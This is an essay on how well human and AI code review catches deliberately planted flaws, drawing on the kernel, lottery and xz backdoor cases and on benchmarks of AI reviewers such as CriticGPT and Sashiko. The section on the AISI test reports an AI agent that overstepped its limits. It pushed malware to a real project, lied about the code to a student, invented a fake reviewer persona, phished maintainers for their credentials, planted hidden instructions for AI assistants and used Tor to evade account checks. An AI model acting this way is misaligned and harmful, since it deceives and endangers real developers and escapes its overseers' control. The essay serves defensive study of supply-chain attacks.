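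McVoy did not realise at first what he had found. According to a news report reposted at captnemo.in (2018), he reported the change to the kernel's mailing list as a procedural annoyance. One developer on the list thought the new lines looked odd, and another, Chad Kitching, suggested that they were a back door. McVoy (2003), in *Re: BK2CVS problem*, agreed within 17 minutes and added, "Good eyes, I missed that."

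McVoy knew that someone had altered the file without permission, but he still missed the flaw in two lines of code. Other people recognised it the same day, but they also had only two lines to read and good reason to be suspicious. Readers who noticed nothing had no reason to write to the list, so the exchange can't show what share of readers would have seen the flaw.

Douglas Jones, a computer scientist at the University of Iowa, drew a lesson from the case for people who examine voting software. In Jones (2003), *Thwarted Linux backdoor*, he called it a good example of the subtle attacks that a source code examiner must be ready to catch. His description of the flaw is fair, but the case is less useful as evidence about examiners, because a comparison of two copies exposed the change before anyone had recognised the flaw by reading it.

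Avoiding review also limited the attack's reach. CNCF's *Linux Kernel CVS Repository Hack*, an entry in a catalogue of such attacks, rates the impact as low because the clone was only a mirror. People who built their kernels from the clone were at risk, but changes made there didn't normally reach the master.

### The lottery's own security director

Eddie Tipton was the information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which runs games for a group of American state lotteries, and he wrote software that several of them used to draw winning numbers. Security Affairs, citing prosecutors' evidence, reported that he added code that made the draws predictable on specific days of the year. His brother Tommy, a former justice of the peace, and a Texas businessman named Robert Rhodes helped collect the winnings.

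The earliest rigged draw that investigators identified took place in Colorado in November 2005. Others followed in Wisconsin, Kansas, Iowa and Oklahoma. The winning numbers did not look suspicious, because any set of numbers is as likely as any other.

The way the group tried to collect one prize led to the discovery of the fraud. A ticket bought in Iowa in December 2010 had won a Hot Lotto jackpot, but nobody came forward for almost a year. Shortly before the deadline, a lawyer claimed the money for a trust in Belize and would not say who had bought the ticket. The Iowa Lottery refused to pay. In 2014 investigators published a shop's security video of the buyer, and people who knew Tipton recognised him.

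A jury convicted Tipton in 2015 of rigging that draw, worth $14.3 million. Prosecutors still had no copy of the code and argued, wrongly, that he had used a program that deleted itself. Investigators later found the code still on a machine that had drawn a jackpot in Wisconsin in 2007. By then, more than ten years had passed since the draw in Colorado. Tipton eventually pleaded guilty to installing software that let him fix draws and was sentenced to up to 25 years, according to Card Player's *Former Iowa Lottery Computer Programmer Gets 25 Years For Rigging Drawings*.

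Outside specialists had checked the machines, but they may never have seen the rigged code. Prosecutors said in 2016 that the forensic examination of one machine showed someone had installed the code after a security firm audited that machine. If so, the auditors had examined a clean version, and their approval is no evidence of how well they reviewed it. But Tipton's software ran in several states over several years, and examiners elsewhere may have reviewed the rigged version.

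Even a careful certificate applies only to the copy the laboratory examined. GLI, a large laboratory that tests gambling equipment, issued a *Certificate of Integrity* in 2021 for an unrelated number generator. It ran statistical tests on the generator's output and inspected its source code, and it limited its findings to the software and hardware it had examined. Such a certificate may not apply to the machine that draws the numbers five years later, because that machine may contain different files.

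Tipton's generator would almost certainly have passed statistical tests because it behaved normally except on particular dates, like the contest programs that miscounted only on election day. Someone reading the source code would have had a better chance of catching the tampering, since a lottery program has no obvious reason to treat some dates differently, but only if the source was complete and matched the program on the machine.

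A lottery can record a digital fingerprint of the certified files and check that the machine's files match it before each draw. But an organisation might well give the job of running that check to its information security director.

### The maintainer who hid a back door in xz

xz Utils is a set of programs for compressing files, and most versions of Linux include it. For years a volunteer named Lasse Collin looked after it largely alone. In 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began to send him useful patches. The following year, accounts with little other presence online complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow, and urged him to share control. He gave Jia Tan the right to commit changes and later to publish releases. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name, or whether the same person or group ran the accounts that complained.

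The back door was in two xz releases, 5.6.0 from late February 2024 and 5.6.1 from 9 March. It targeted SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. SSH doesn't use xz directly, but several Linux distributions had made changes to SSH that loaded the xz library as a side effect.

In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) distinguished the parts of the backdoor that were publicly visible in the project's repository from the part that existed only in the packaged release archives that distributions download.

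| Where it was | What it contained | What a reviewer could have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | Most of the malicious code, compressed and scrambled inside two files labelled as test data | Two unreadable files that no test in version 5.6.0 used |
| Release files only | An altered build script that unpacked the code and inserted it into the library | Nothing, because the repository did not contain the altered script |

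The disguise suited a compression library, which needs damaged files to test how it handles them. A file named `bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz` would not surprise anybody. A diff can't usefully display such a file, so the reviewer sees only that it is new and has to trust the author about its contents.

Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) slightly overstated the case when it concluded that looking at the repository would not reveal anything amiss. Freund noticed afterwards that no test used the two files, and Jia Tan would have had trouble answering a reviewer who asked which test needed them. But the question would have exposed only two unexplained files, because the script that made them dangerous was elsewhere.

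It is also doubtful that anyone besides the attacker, Jia Tan, examined the files before the release. Jia Tan had spent more than two years gaining the right to commit to the repository without anyone's approval, so the project had no reviewer whose failure could count as evidence against code review.

Freund, a developer of the database PostgreSQL, found the back door because it slowed down SSH logins. Over several weeks he had noticed that logins on his test systems were using too much processor time, and that a tool for finding memory errors was reporting problems. He measured a failed login at 0.8 seconds with the new library and 0.3 seconds without it. At first he suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy of the package, but then he traced the problem to xz itself. He published his report on 29 March, about five weeks after the first bad release. By then few distributions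 had adopted either bad version, most of them only in pre-release editions.

The back door caused crashes and memory errors on some systems. Jia Tan had already responded with version 5.6.1, which contained workarounds and an adjusted copy of the malicious code. Freund thought it more likely that the maintainer was involved than that someone had taken over an innocent maintainer's computer, because the maintainer had discussed these supposed fixes on several mailing lists.

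The discovery on 29 March cast doubt on Jia Tan's other work. The same day, Ivan Delalande (2024) replied that the same person had been involved in a recent series of Linux kernel patches and that he hoped it would get extra scrutiny. Until then, Jia Tan's good reputation had been an advantage in the review of those patches.

A comparison like the one in 2003 could in principle have exposed the altered build script, which was in the release files but not in the repository. But McVoy's two copies were supposed to be identical, so a single difference was enough to suggest tampering. Release files for software like xz normally include build scripts that the repository lacks, because a tool generates them when the maintainer packages the release. One more difference would not have stood out unless somebody had generated the scripts again and compared the results.

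### An AI agent with two GitHub accounts

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. The test was not intended to study code review. Each model worked as an agent, carrying out a long task step by step without supervision. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

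An agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 failed to reach its target inside the simulation. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent's instructions mistakenly put the intended route off limits. The agent then turned to myNetwork, a real network-scanning program on GitHub, on the mistaken theory that infecting it would open a way into the target. *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (SC Media, 2026) attributes the agent's error to the developer's email address, which happened to use a domain that also appeared in the simulated network's records.

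Under the name miraholt31, the agent submitted a pull request that looked like an ordinary bug fix but contained a hidden program for installing malware. According to Reuters' *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, the first person to find the malicious code was Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas who had no connection with the project. More than 20 employers had turned him down for internships, and he was looking for projects to contribute to in order to improve his GitHub profile. A human maintainer also refused to approve the pull request, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that the maintainer caught the code.

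Demir posted a public warning. The agent replied that the code was harmless, then changed it and claimed the suspicious part was left over from private testing. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), the corrected version contained a new variant of the malware. A maintainer who accepted the apology and merged this version without rereading the code would have let the malware into the project.

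The agent also created a second account in the name of a German engineer, Lena Brandt. "Brandt" claimed to have reviewed the code independently and found it clean, and wanted the maintainer to accept it. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude for a second opinion, and stood by his warning. The maintainer then closed the pull request "for security reasons".

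The whole sequence took 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026). In the xz case, the unexplained accounts had pressed an overworked volunteer to trust a person, and the back door came about two years later. The agent's second account pressed for a single change right away, from a contributor with no history. This took much less time and effort, but it also made the attempt much easier to doubt.

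The agent also tried to bypass the maintainer. It sent him and another developer emails with malicious downloads, partly to steal the GitHub credentials it needed to merge the change itself. It also hid instructions for AI coding assistants that might read its work. If the emails had succeeded, the agent might have merged the change before Demir gave his warning.

AISI learned what its agent was doing from a different signal when, on 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had been using Tor to get past GitHub's checks on new accounts. The institute stopped the tests within about an hour. Like the recipients of the Minnesota patches, the maintainer had unknowingly taken part in a test, but in this case the testers had also been unaware of the maintainer's involvement.

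Of the four cases, this is the clearest success for reading code, but it was a fairly easy one. The code had no innocent explanation once Demir had run it, and neither account had a reputation that might have made the maintainer hesitate. It is unclear what the maintainer would have done if a student hadn't been looking for something to put on his résumé.

### Where the first warning came from

| Case | Who made the change | Review before it took effect | First warning | Time until discovery |
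|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel copy, 2003 | Intruder using a developer's name | None | The copy did not match its master | About a day |
| Lottery draws, from 2005 | The lottery association's security director | Outside audit, possibly of a clean version | A suspicious claim for a prize | Six years to the first suspicion, ten to the code |
| xz Utils, 2024 | A maintainer using the name Jia Tan | No approval needed | Slow logins and memory errors | About five weeks |
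| myNetwork, 2026 | AI agent using two false names | Public pull request | A bystander examined the code | Less than a day and a half |

Review gave the first warning in only one of the four cases, and that reviewer was a passer-by who confirmed his suspicion by running the code. In a fifth case, as in most of the others, the first warning came from something other than review. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* mentions that in April 2021 a user warned the software company Codecov that one of its scripts no longer matched its published checksum, a number calculated from a file's contents. Again, a mismatch had revealed that somebody altered the code.

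These cases are much better evidence that attackers avoid review when they can than that reviewers read badly. Nobody had a chance to review the change to the kernel copy. In xz, the project's rules didn't require a second reader, and the part that activated the back door never entered the repository. The lottery's auditors may have seen only clean code. Only the agent, which had no access of its own, had to submit its change to another person, and within hours it was looking for a way around him.

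The other signals also depended on something the attacker did badly or could not control. The intruder in 2003 apparently didn't know that the scripts checked each change for its link to the master. Jia Tan's code took half a second too long. Tipton's group waited almost a year to claim a jackpot and then tried to do so anonymously. A more careful attacker could have avoided at least the last two mistakes. An employee who alters a company's internal software, including at an AI developer, may produce no suspicious payment.

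Reading the code still mattered after someone had noticed a problem. Kernel developers had to read it to discover that McVoy's procedural annoyance was an attack, and Freund needed days of investigation to trace a slow login to a back door. Organisations that investigate odd behaviour only when it causes serious trouble would have ignored both warning signs.

### Why known cases cannot give a detection rate

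Review caught one of these four attacks, but its detection rate for real attacks can't be calculated from them because the rate must count all attempts, and the public knows about only some.

Undiscovered tampering is missing from these cases, and the Tipton case suggests how much that can leave out. Tipton confessed to rigging draws in five states, but only the claim in Iowa made officials suspicious at the time. If his group had never tried to claim that prize, officials might still not know about any of the rigged draws.

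AISI's tests allow a similar comparison, because the institute recorded everything its agents did. The Tor alert led investigators to one run in which an agent had submitted malicious code. They then searched all 122 runs and found unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5. Most of these actions were not attempts to get code past a reviewer, so they can't be added to the table, but they show how much one alert can miss even when an organisation is monitoring its own machines.

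Few organisations have complete records of this kind, and searching them is hard. After other incidents in which its models had reached real systems during tests, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first automatic scan had flagged. The review found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier search had missed one of those four. Human attackers leave no comparable record, since their plans and abandoned attempts seldom appear in the victim's logs.

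Attempts that reviewers quietly reject are also missing, and their absence distorts the figure in the opposite direction. A maintainer who recognises a malicious change may close it without comment. Others reject a planted flaw without knowing that it is one, as the recipients of the Minnesota patches did. Demir's warning became news because a government institute's AI model was behind the pull request. If an ordinary criminal had sent it, the closed request would probably have gone unnoticed on a small project's page.

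The two gaps don't cancel out predictably. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts. Reviewers recognise 40 planted flaws, stop another 20 changes for unrelated reasons and accept the remaining 40. Four of the recognised attempts become public, and somebody later discovers 10 of the accepted ones. The public then knows of 14 attacks, of which review caught 4, or 29%.

Now suppose reviewers recognise only 10 of the 100 attempts, stop the same 20 for unrelated reasons and accept 70. If 4 of the recognised attempts become public and somebody discovers 10 of the accepted ones, the public record is identical to that of the first example, even though the real detection rate is 10% instead of 40%. Collecting more known cases would not help to tell the two examples apart, because we don't know how often each kind of attempt becomes public.

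Planted flaws can also pass for honest mistakes, and a developer who finds an old flaw that looks like a slip normally fixes it and records a bug. The `=` in the kernel copy looked suspicious partly because someone had broken into a server to put it there. If the same character had arrived years earlier in a long patch from a respected contributor, whoever found it might have corrected it as a typing mistake. Attacks are therefore most likely to be recorded as attacks when no honest person could have written the code, as with malware packed inside a test file.

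The times in the table are also biased, because they cover only attacks that somebody discovered. A back door planted in 2015 that is still working undetected today isn't included. Unless every successful attack is eventually discovered, the typical delay among known cases must be shorter than among all successful attacks. Tipton's ten years are probably a better warning than the single day in 2003, and even his tampering was discovered only because he wanted the money.

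## AI systems tested on deliberately inserted flaws

The student who spotted the malware in myNetwork asked a chatbot for a second opinion before standing by his warning. Experimenters can test how good such opinions are by giving AI systems code with planted flaws. Some tests give the system about a page of code to read, while others give it a whole program and enough computing power to run it for days.

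### OpenAI's bug-finding critic

In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that points out mistakes in ChatGPT's code. OpenAI pays contractors to rate ChatGPT's answers and trains the chatbot on their ratings, so if a contractor overlooks a bug, the training may reward the buggy code.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested AI critics by having contractors plant subtle bugs in ChatGPT's answers. Most of the answers were no longer than a page of code. The contractors tried each bug on an AI critic, which was supposed to miss it at least once in three attempts. Nobody strictly enforced this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. The contractors also described each bug as if they had caught it in code review, so that graders could tell whether a reviewer had found it.

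The human reviewers came from the same pool of contractors and reported a median of five years' Python experience. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer and could run the code and look things up, while CriticGPT could only read. Even so, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that the contractors made fewer comments. Some contractors also didn't know the software libraries involved, and some of the bugs were very hard to find. The researchers concede that better human reviewers surely exist.

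The contractors had tried to hide the bugs from a machine rather than from a person, which should have favoured the human reviewers. CriticGPT had trained on thousands of examples, most of them with bugs planted in the same way, and a real attacker's flaws might look quite different. But ordinary ChatGPT, which did not have this training, also did better than the contractors.

CriticGPT also flagged code that was fine. One task was to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called `/safedir`. ChatGPT's function checked only that the file's path began with `/safedir`, so it would also have opened a file in `/safedir-old`. CriticGPT caught this mistake, but it also flagged the function because it could only read files, although the task required nothing more. It reported trivial problems and nonexistent bugs much more often than the contractors did. Models that reported more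 nonexistent bugs also tended to catch more real ones, much like the developers who reviewed Anchor CMS.

In the team condition, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. They often deleted comments or kept them unchanged, and less often added their own. The teams' reviews covered more of the serious problems than reviews by people alone, and contained fewer invented problems than reviews by CriticGPT alone. They did not cover more problems than CriticGPT's own reviews, so people helped mainly by removing false alarms.

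OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that when a person reviewed code with the AI critic, other contractors preferred the result to an unassisted person's review more than 60% of the time. It also reports that the critic sometimes misled its users by flagging bugs that didn't exist. The 60% figure comes from reviews of ChatGPT's own mistakes, which people had already caught once and which were easier to find than the planted bugs, so it may overstate how well a person with the critic would do against an attacker.

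In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct, without running either. Criticisms from an early version of the critic did not significantly help them.

In a post on its alignment blog about a later reviewer based on GPT-5.1-Codex, OpenAI wrote that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. OpenAI also concluded that a code reviewer needs access to the whole repository and the ability to run code.

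### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year competition for programs that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it and announced the results of the seven-team final in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the competition's records in *SoK*. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models, and its system worked alone for about 143 hours.

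The scored tasks used 24 open-source projects, including xz. The projects ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of C or Java. The system searched a whole program in 16 tasks and examined a code change in 32. The organisers had injected 63 vulnerabilities, about half of them in each kind of task. They wrote most of them by hand so that a language model could not have seen them in training, as it might have seen old contest entries.

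According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), teams in the final found 54 of the 63 injected vulnerabilities (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). At the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and repaired 25%. DARPA first counted 70 injected vulnerabilities and later corrected the total to 63, so some accounts still give a detection rate of 77% for the final.

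The 86% is the combined result of seven systems, and a project that installed only one of them should expect a lower figure. However, several systems failed partway through for reasons unrelated to their ability to find flaws. Testing the network analyser Wireshark took about a terabyte of disk space, which probably caused two of the leading systems to stall.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as a successful submission, such as a proof that a flaw exists or a working repair, and several teams could score for the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. Dividing that total by the 72 flaws DARPA counted (54 injected and 18 real) gives about $5,000 per flaw, excluding engineers' salaries.

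The 18 real flaws were already in the projects before the competition, and the maintainers had apparently found only one of them independently. Zhang and colleagues count 25 real flaws, in ten projects. After the final, DARPA paid the teams to search other important software, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that they had found 83 vulnerabilities by the time this work ended in March 2026. These discoveries show that the systems can find more than the kinds of flaw the organisers thought of injecting, but they don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many flaws remain.

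The final also included a small test of whether the systems could recognise false alarms. Organisers sent them 13 warnings from code-scanning tools, of which 8 were right and 5 were wrong. Two teams that relied mainly on a language model's judgement assessed 10 and 9 correctly, compared with the 8 they would have got by always answering "right".

All these scores are out of date. Theori, the third-placed team, mainly used the models Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. The companies that made those models have since released much stronger ones.

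### Reading code and running it

Most of the systems relied heavily on fuzzing, which works roughly as follows:

1. The fuzzer runs the program on a sample input, such as an ordinary message.
2. It changes the input slightly, perhaps by lengthening the message, and runs the program again.
3. If the new input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for further changes.
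4. When the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input that caused the crash.

Testers usually add a sanitizer, which stops the program as soon as it misuses memory, even if it would otherwise have kept running. A reviewer has to notice the wrong comparison to catch the flaw in the server whose length check accepts a message one byte too long. A fuzzer can instead try many messages until one is a byte too long, and the sanitizer then reports the extra byte.

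Zhang and colleagues tried ordinary fuzzing, without a language model, on the 63 injected vulnerabilities. It found 34 of them (30 of the 40 in C programs and 4 of the 23 in Java). The organisers had made some of the C flaws easy to trigger because they wanted to test repairs. The three runs took 8,906 processor-hours, or about a year on one processor.

The competing systems found 22 flaws that ordinary fuzzing missed. Zhang and colleagues credit this mainly to language models, which could work out what input the code accepted. Random changes to a spreadsheet file usually produce a file that the program rejects. A model can read the code that parses the file, write a valid spreadsheet and put the dangerous value in the right cell. Of the 22 flaws, 15 were in tasks that showed the system a code change, so seeing a diff seems to help AI systems too.

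These results can't be compared directly with the experiments by Braz and her colleagues. Their participants had to find flaws by reading, while the 86% measures what seven systems can prove with days of computing.

Running the code can also expose a false alarm. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes an attempt to find vulnerabilities by having AI agents argue over each suspected flaw. More than 80 agents, including some told to dispute the claim, agreed that OpenSSL contained a flaw that could help an attacker decrypt messages. One test of the software showed that the flaw did not exist.

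If each agent had had an independent 50% chance of rejecting the claim, the chance of 80 endorsements in a row would have been less than one in a trillion trillion. The agents were clearly not independent, so the researchers learned much less from 80 readings than from one experiment.

One injected flaw in systemd, a program that starts and manages services on Linux, caused a crash only on the second run with the same input, so AI systems that checked each result only once discarded valid evidence of the flaw.

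Repairs were even harder to verify by running the program. Zhang and colleagues had two AI coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and a simpler one, repair the injected flaws, then kept the repairs that passed every automatic check. Experts who read these repairs judged 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the simpler agent's to be wrong. One repair stopped a crash in an image library but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours, which none of the tests covered.

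### A blocked change with the wrong diagnosis

More recent benchmarks test AI reviewers on individual changes, as in code review. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) planted 208 attacks in ten real projects and found that AI reviewers, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, detected 50–60% of them when reviewing one change at a time.

In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI reviewers that block a dangerous change do so for the right reason. They collected 89 malicious pull requests and 50 sound ones. They made many of the malicious ones by undoing or leaving out part of a real security fix. Before grading any reviews, they wrote down the flaw a reviewer should name in each change and the evidence that would establish it. A review earned full credit only if it blocked the change, identified the flaw and supported the diagnosis with the right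 code.

In one case, the program let a user fetch a saved job by its number without checking that the job belonged to the user's project, so anyone who knew or guessed a number could reach another project's data. The AI reviewer blocked the change, but only for possibly displaying a secret on the user's screen. An author who fixed only the display would have left the missing check unfixed.

Chen and colleagues compared CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, with PRGuard, a reviewer they built and ran on a DeepSeek model. On 31 malicious changes, the two blocked nearly the same number, but PRGuard identified 38% more of the flaws. The difference was largest in 14 changes where the flaw was a missing check. Each reviewer blocked nine of them, but PRGuard identified three times as many flaws. There were only 14 flaws to find, so CodeRabbit identified at most four, and at least five of its nine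 blocks must have been for other reasons.

In a further test on 12 real flaws from working software, PRGuard and CodeRabbit each blocked 10 of the changes. PRGuard gave a correct and supported diagnosis for all 10, but its score is inflated because it had originally found these 12 flaws. CodeRabbit's result is more informative, and it gave such a diagnosis for only four of the 10 changes it blocked. In the Minnesota experiment, human maintainers had also stopped flawed patches without recognising the planted flaws.

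### Back doors and false alarms

Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* tests a harder version of the task. The company hid back doors in servers and other network software, then gave AI models only the compiled programs, which contain machine instructions rather than readable source code. The models had specialist tools for analyzing them. To pass, they had to report that a back door was present and locate it.

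| Model | Back doors found | Sound programs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, highest effort setting | 46% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 also found 49%. The effort setting seems to matter a lot, since GPT-5.2-Codex found only 9% at its ordinary setting. Later models did not always do better, as GPT-5.4 found 18% at its highest setting. Only some of the benchmark's 33 tasks use sound programs, so a false-alarm rate of 0% may reflect little more than a short run of correct answers. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) at Quesma introduced the benchmark in February 2026, and newer models have since superseded those in the table. Reviewers with the source code would presumably find more back doors than these models did.

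Other work suggests that false alarms are a general weakness of language models. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested how well five models could judge whether code met its requirements, and found that they often rejected correct code. More elaborate instructions could make this worse, and the models sometimes produced persuasive justifications for incorrect judgments.

*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes LILY, a tool that has a much lower false-alarm rate and doesn't use a language model. Ordinary fuzzing misses most back doors because they don't crash the program. In 2011, for example, attackers altered the release files of vsFTPd, a file-transfer server, so that anyone who gave the user name `:)` got full control of the machine while the server kept working normally.

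LILY also runs a fuzzer, but it monitors the program's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm only if an input triggers behavior that is unusual for the new version and that the old version does not show with the same input. For example, the new version of a file-transfer server might open a command line after receiving a strange user name, while the old version does not. LILY then shows the maintainers which lines are responsible.

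Kokkonis and colleagues tested LILY on 13 commits with back doors and 432 without, running it on each commit 20 times, for ten minutes each time. On average, it detected 90% of the back doors and falsely flagged 0.2% of the commits without them. When it compared whole releases instead, it detected 83% and falsely flagged 4.3%. The commit result covers only 13 back doors, so it may not hold for other kinds of back door.

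Even a very low false-alarm rate matters when attacks are rare. Suppose one commit in 10,000 contains a back door. At LILY's rates, maintainers would probably catch it but would also have to dismiss about 20 false alarms. A reviewer that flagged 17% of sound commits would raise about 1,700 false alarms, and after a few hundred, the maintainers would probably ignore the correct warning too.

### Flaws that no crash reveals

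An AI system does best when it can demonstrate a flaw to someone who doubts it. The table applies this to some of the flaws described so far and, in the last row, to an invented example.

| Planted flaw | What would demonstrate it | What the checker must know first |
|---|---|---|
| Server accepts a message one byte too long | A crash or a sanitizer warning | Nothing about the server's purpose |
| A certain user name gives full control | The server opens a command line | What the server normally does |
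| User can fetch another project's data | A test in which one project reads another's data | That the projects must be separate |
| Employee "buys" minus five holiday days | A negative price | That the number of days must be positive |
| Program sends error reports to an outside company | Nothing in the program's behaviour | Whether the organisation agreed to it |

The first flaw suits fuzzing, because almost no program is supposed to write outside its own memory. The next two can also produce clear evidence, but somebody has to know what behaviour would be wrong. A fuzzer would miss the holiday flaw, because the routine multiplies two numbers correctly. But if the project has a written rule that nobody can buy fewer than one day, a simple automatic test can catch the flaw.

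The error reports are different because the code may do exactly what its author says. She might write that the new company will help find bugs faster, and the program would send the reports there correctly. An AI reviewer could trace where the data goes and point out that the destination is new. Recognising an attack would require knowing that the company belongs to the author's friend or that nobody approved the arrangement, and neither fact is in the code.

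The same limit applies to LILY. A voting program that adds a vote to the wrong candidate's total may open the same files and send the same messages as a correct one, so LILY would probably not detect the flaw.

CriticGPT had more to go on than most reviewers because it saw the user's request as well as ChatGPT's answer, so it could check the code against what the user wanted. In code review, the description of what the code should do often comes from the person who wrote it. Chen and colleagues therefore treat everything in a pull request as untrustworthy, including its comments and tests, and expect a reviewer to check the author's claims against the rest of the repository. This works only if the repository already records the rule that the code breaks, such as that users must not see each other's data.

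A project can make such flaws easier to detect by writing its rules as tests before anyone proposes a change. For the voting program, a test could cast a known set of ballots on several simulated dates and compare the totals. Someone other than the author of a change should control those tests, because an attacker who can edit them can change them so that her flaw passes.

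## AI reviewers in daily use

The Linux kernel's maintainers recognised only one of the three flaws that the Minnesota researchers planted. An AI reviewer called Sashiko now also reads contributors' patches. Gushchin (2026) announced it in March, in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, as a service that covers the kernel's main mailing list and several others. Sashiko uses Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Google, Gushchin's employer, pays for the computing. The Linux Foundation owns Sashiko's code, which anyone can download.

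### How Sashiko examines a patch

The documentation, Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, lists 11 stages:

1. Work out what the patch is for and whether the idea is sound.
2. Compare the code with the author's description and note anything missing or unmentioned.
3. Follow the code in the order it runs, looking for logic errors and mishandled failures.
4. Look for memory that the code never releases, releases twice or uses after release.
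5. Look for clashes between pieces of code that run at the same time.
6. Look for security holes, such as writing outside the memory set aside.
7. In drivers, check how the code controls the hardware.
8. Merge duplicate concerns.
9. Weigh the remaining concerns against those that earlier stages dismissed, and keep only the ones that the code supports.
10. Check these again, discard false alarms and estimate how serious the rest are.
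11. Write the result as an email reply with comments beside the relevant lines.

In the Braz experiments, many reviewers missed flaws because they weren't thinking about security. Sashiko's sixth stage checks every patch for security problems, and its fourth covers the kinds of flaw that Wu and Lu planted. None of the stages runs the kernel, whereas the systems in the AI Cyber Challenge could prove a flaw by crashing the program.

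### A test on bugs that people had missed

When kernel developers fix a bug, they often add a "Fixes:" line that names the change responsible. Gushchin used these lines to collect 1,000 recent bugs, without filtering out the difficult ones, and Sashiko found 53.6% of them. A couple of months earlier the rate had been in the low 30s, and he credits the rise to better models and better instructions.

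Human reviewers had missed all 1,000 bugs, so the documentation calls Sashiko "in some sense" better than people already. The comparison is unfair because the test left out every bug that people had caught. Suppose human reviewers catch half of 2,000 buggy patches. If Sashiko finds 53.6% of the other 1,000, people and AI together catch 1,536, or 77%. That would be a large improvement, but it wouldn't show which is the better reviewer, because Sashiko might miss many of the bugs that people catch. The improvement depends on people reviewing as carefully as they did before.

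With 1,000 bugs, chance could shift the result by only about three percentage points, so the choice of bugs is a bigger concern. As far as anyone knows, they were all accidents, and a planted flaw is more likely to resemble the 46% that Sashiko missed. Like Wu and Lu's catch rates, the result also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet. Gushchin doesn't say whether his team improved the instructions using the test bugs, which would make the result too high.

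Sashiko's results may understate its ability. The bugs included build failures and performance problems, and Gushchin notes that nobody could find some of these just by reading the code.

### How many of its warnings are false

Sashiko's developers estimate from limited manual checks that its false alarm rate is "well within 20% range", and they consider most of those false alarms debatable. Some maintainers had a much worse experience.

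Andrew Morton, who runs the kernel's memory-management work, began to wait for Sashiko's review before accepting patches. In the mailing-list thread *mm/huge_memory* (Stoakes, 2026), he wrote that he would not apply a series "unless all Sashiko questions are resolved or convincingly refuted". Lorenzo Stoakes, another memory-management maintainer, asked him not to do this. In his experience, about half of Sashiko's comments were right, a worse record than that of any human reviewer he had met in that area. An AI reviewer can also produce unlimited comments, while contributors and maintainers have to find time to answer them. Morton replied that a 50% hit rate was easily high enough to justify checking the comments, and that merging less code with fewer bugs would be a good trade.

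Two months later, the estimates differed even more. Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, wrote that roughly 80–90% of Sashiko's findings were false alarms. Guenter Roeck, who maintains other parts of the kernel, replied that 80–90% of the findings he had seen were correct, and that he trusted Sashiko's feedback significantly more than human reviews.

Both may be describing their own work accurately. Gushchin had said at the start that Sashiko had good instructions for some parts of the kernel and few for others. Maintainers also seem to disagree about what counts as a false alarm. Sashiko also reads the code around a patch, and may report an old bug that the patch's author did not cause. Brian Exelbierd found that most of its reviews contained no such comments, but that the others often had several, according to LWN's *Exelbierd*. These comments waste the time of an author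 who only wants her patch accepted, but they can still be correct. In May, Kiryl Shutsemau, a developer at Meta, sent fixes for six old bugs that Sashiko had reported while reviewing his other work.

Measuring how often Sashiko objects to good code would require a collection of patches that experts have checked and found sound. Gushchin asked for one in his announcement.

### What a clean report is worth

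Besides false alarms, Kozlowski objected to the "Reviewed-by" tags that Sashiko had started sending when it found nothing wrong with a patch. Kernel developers use this tag to formally vouch for a change, and he argued that only a person can vouch for anything. Gushchin had meant the tags to save maintainers a visit to the website, but he stopped them while the developers discussed an alternative.

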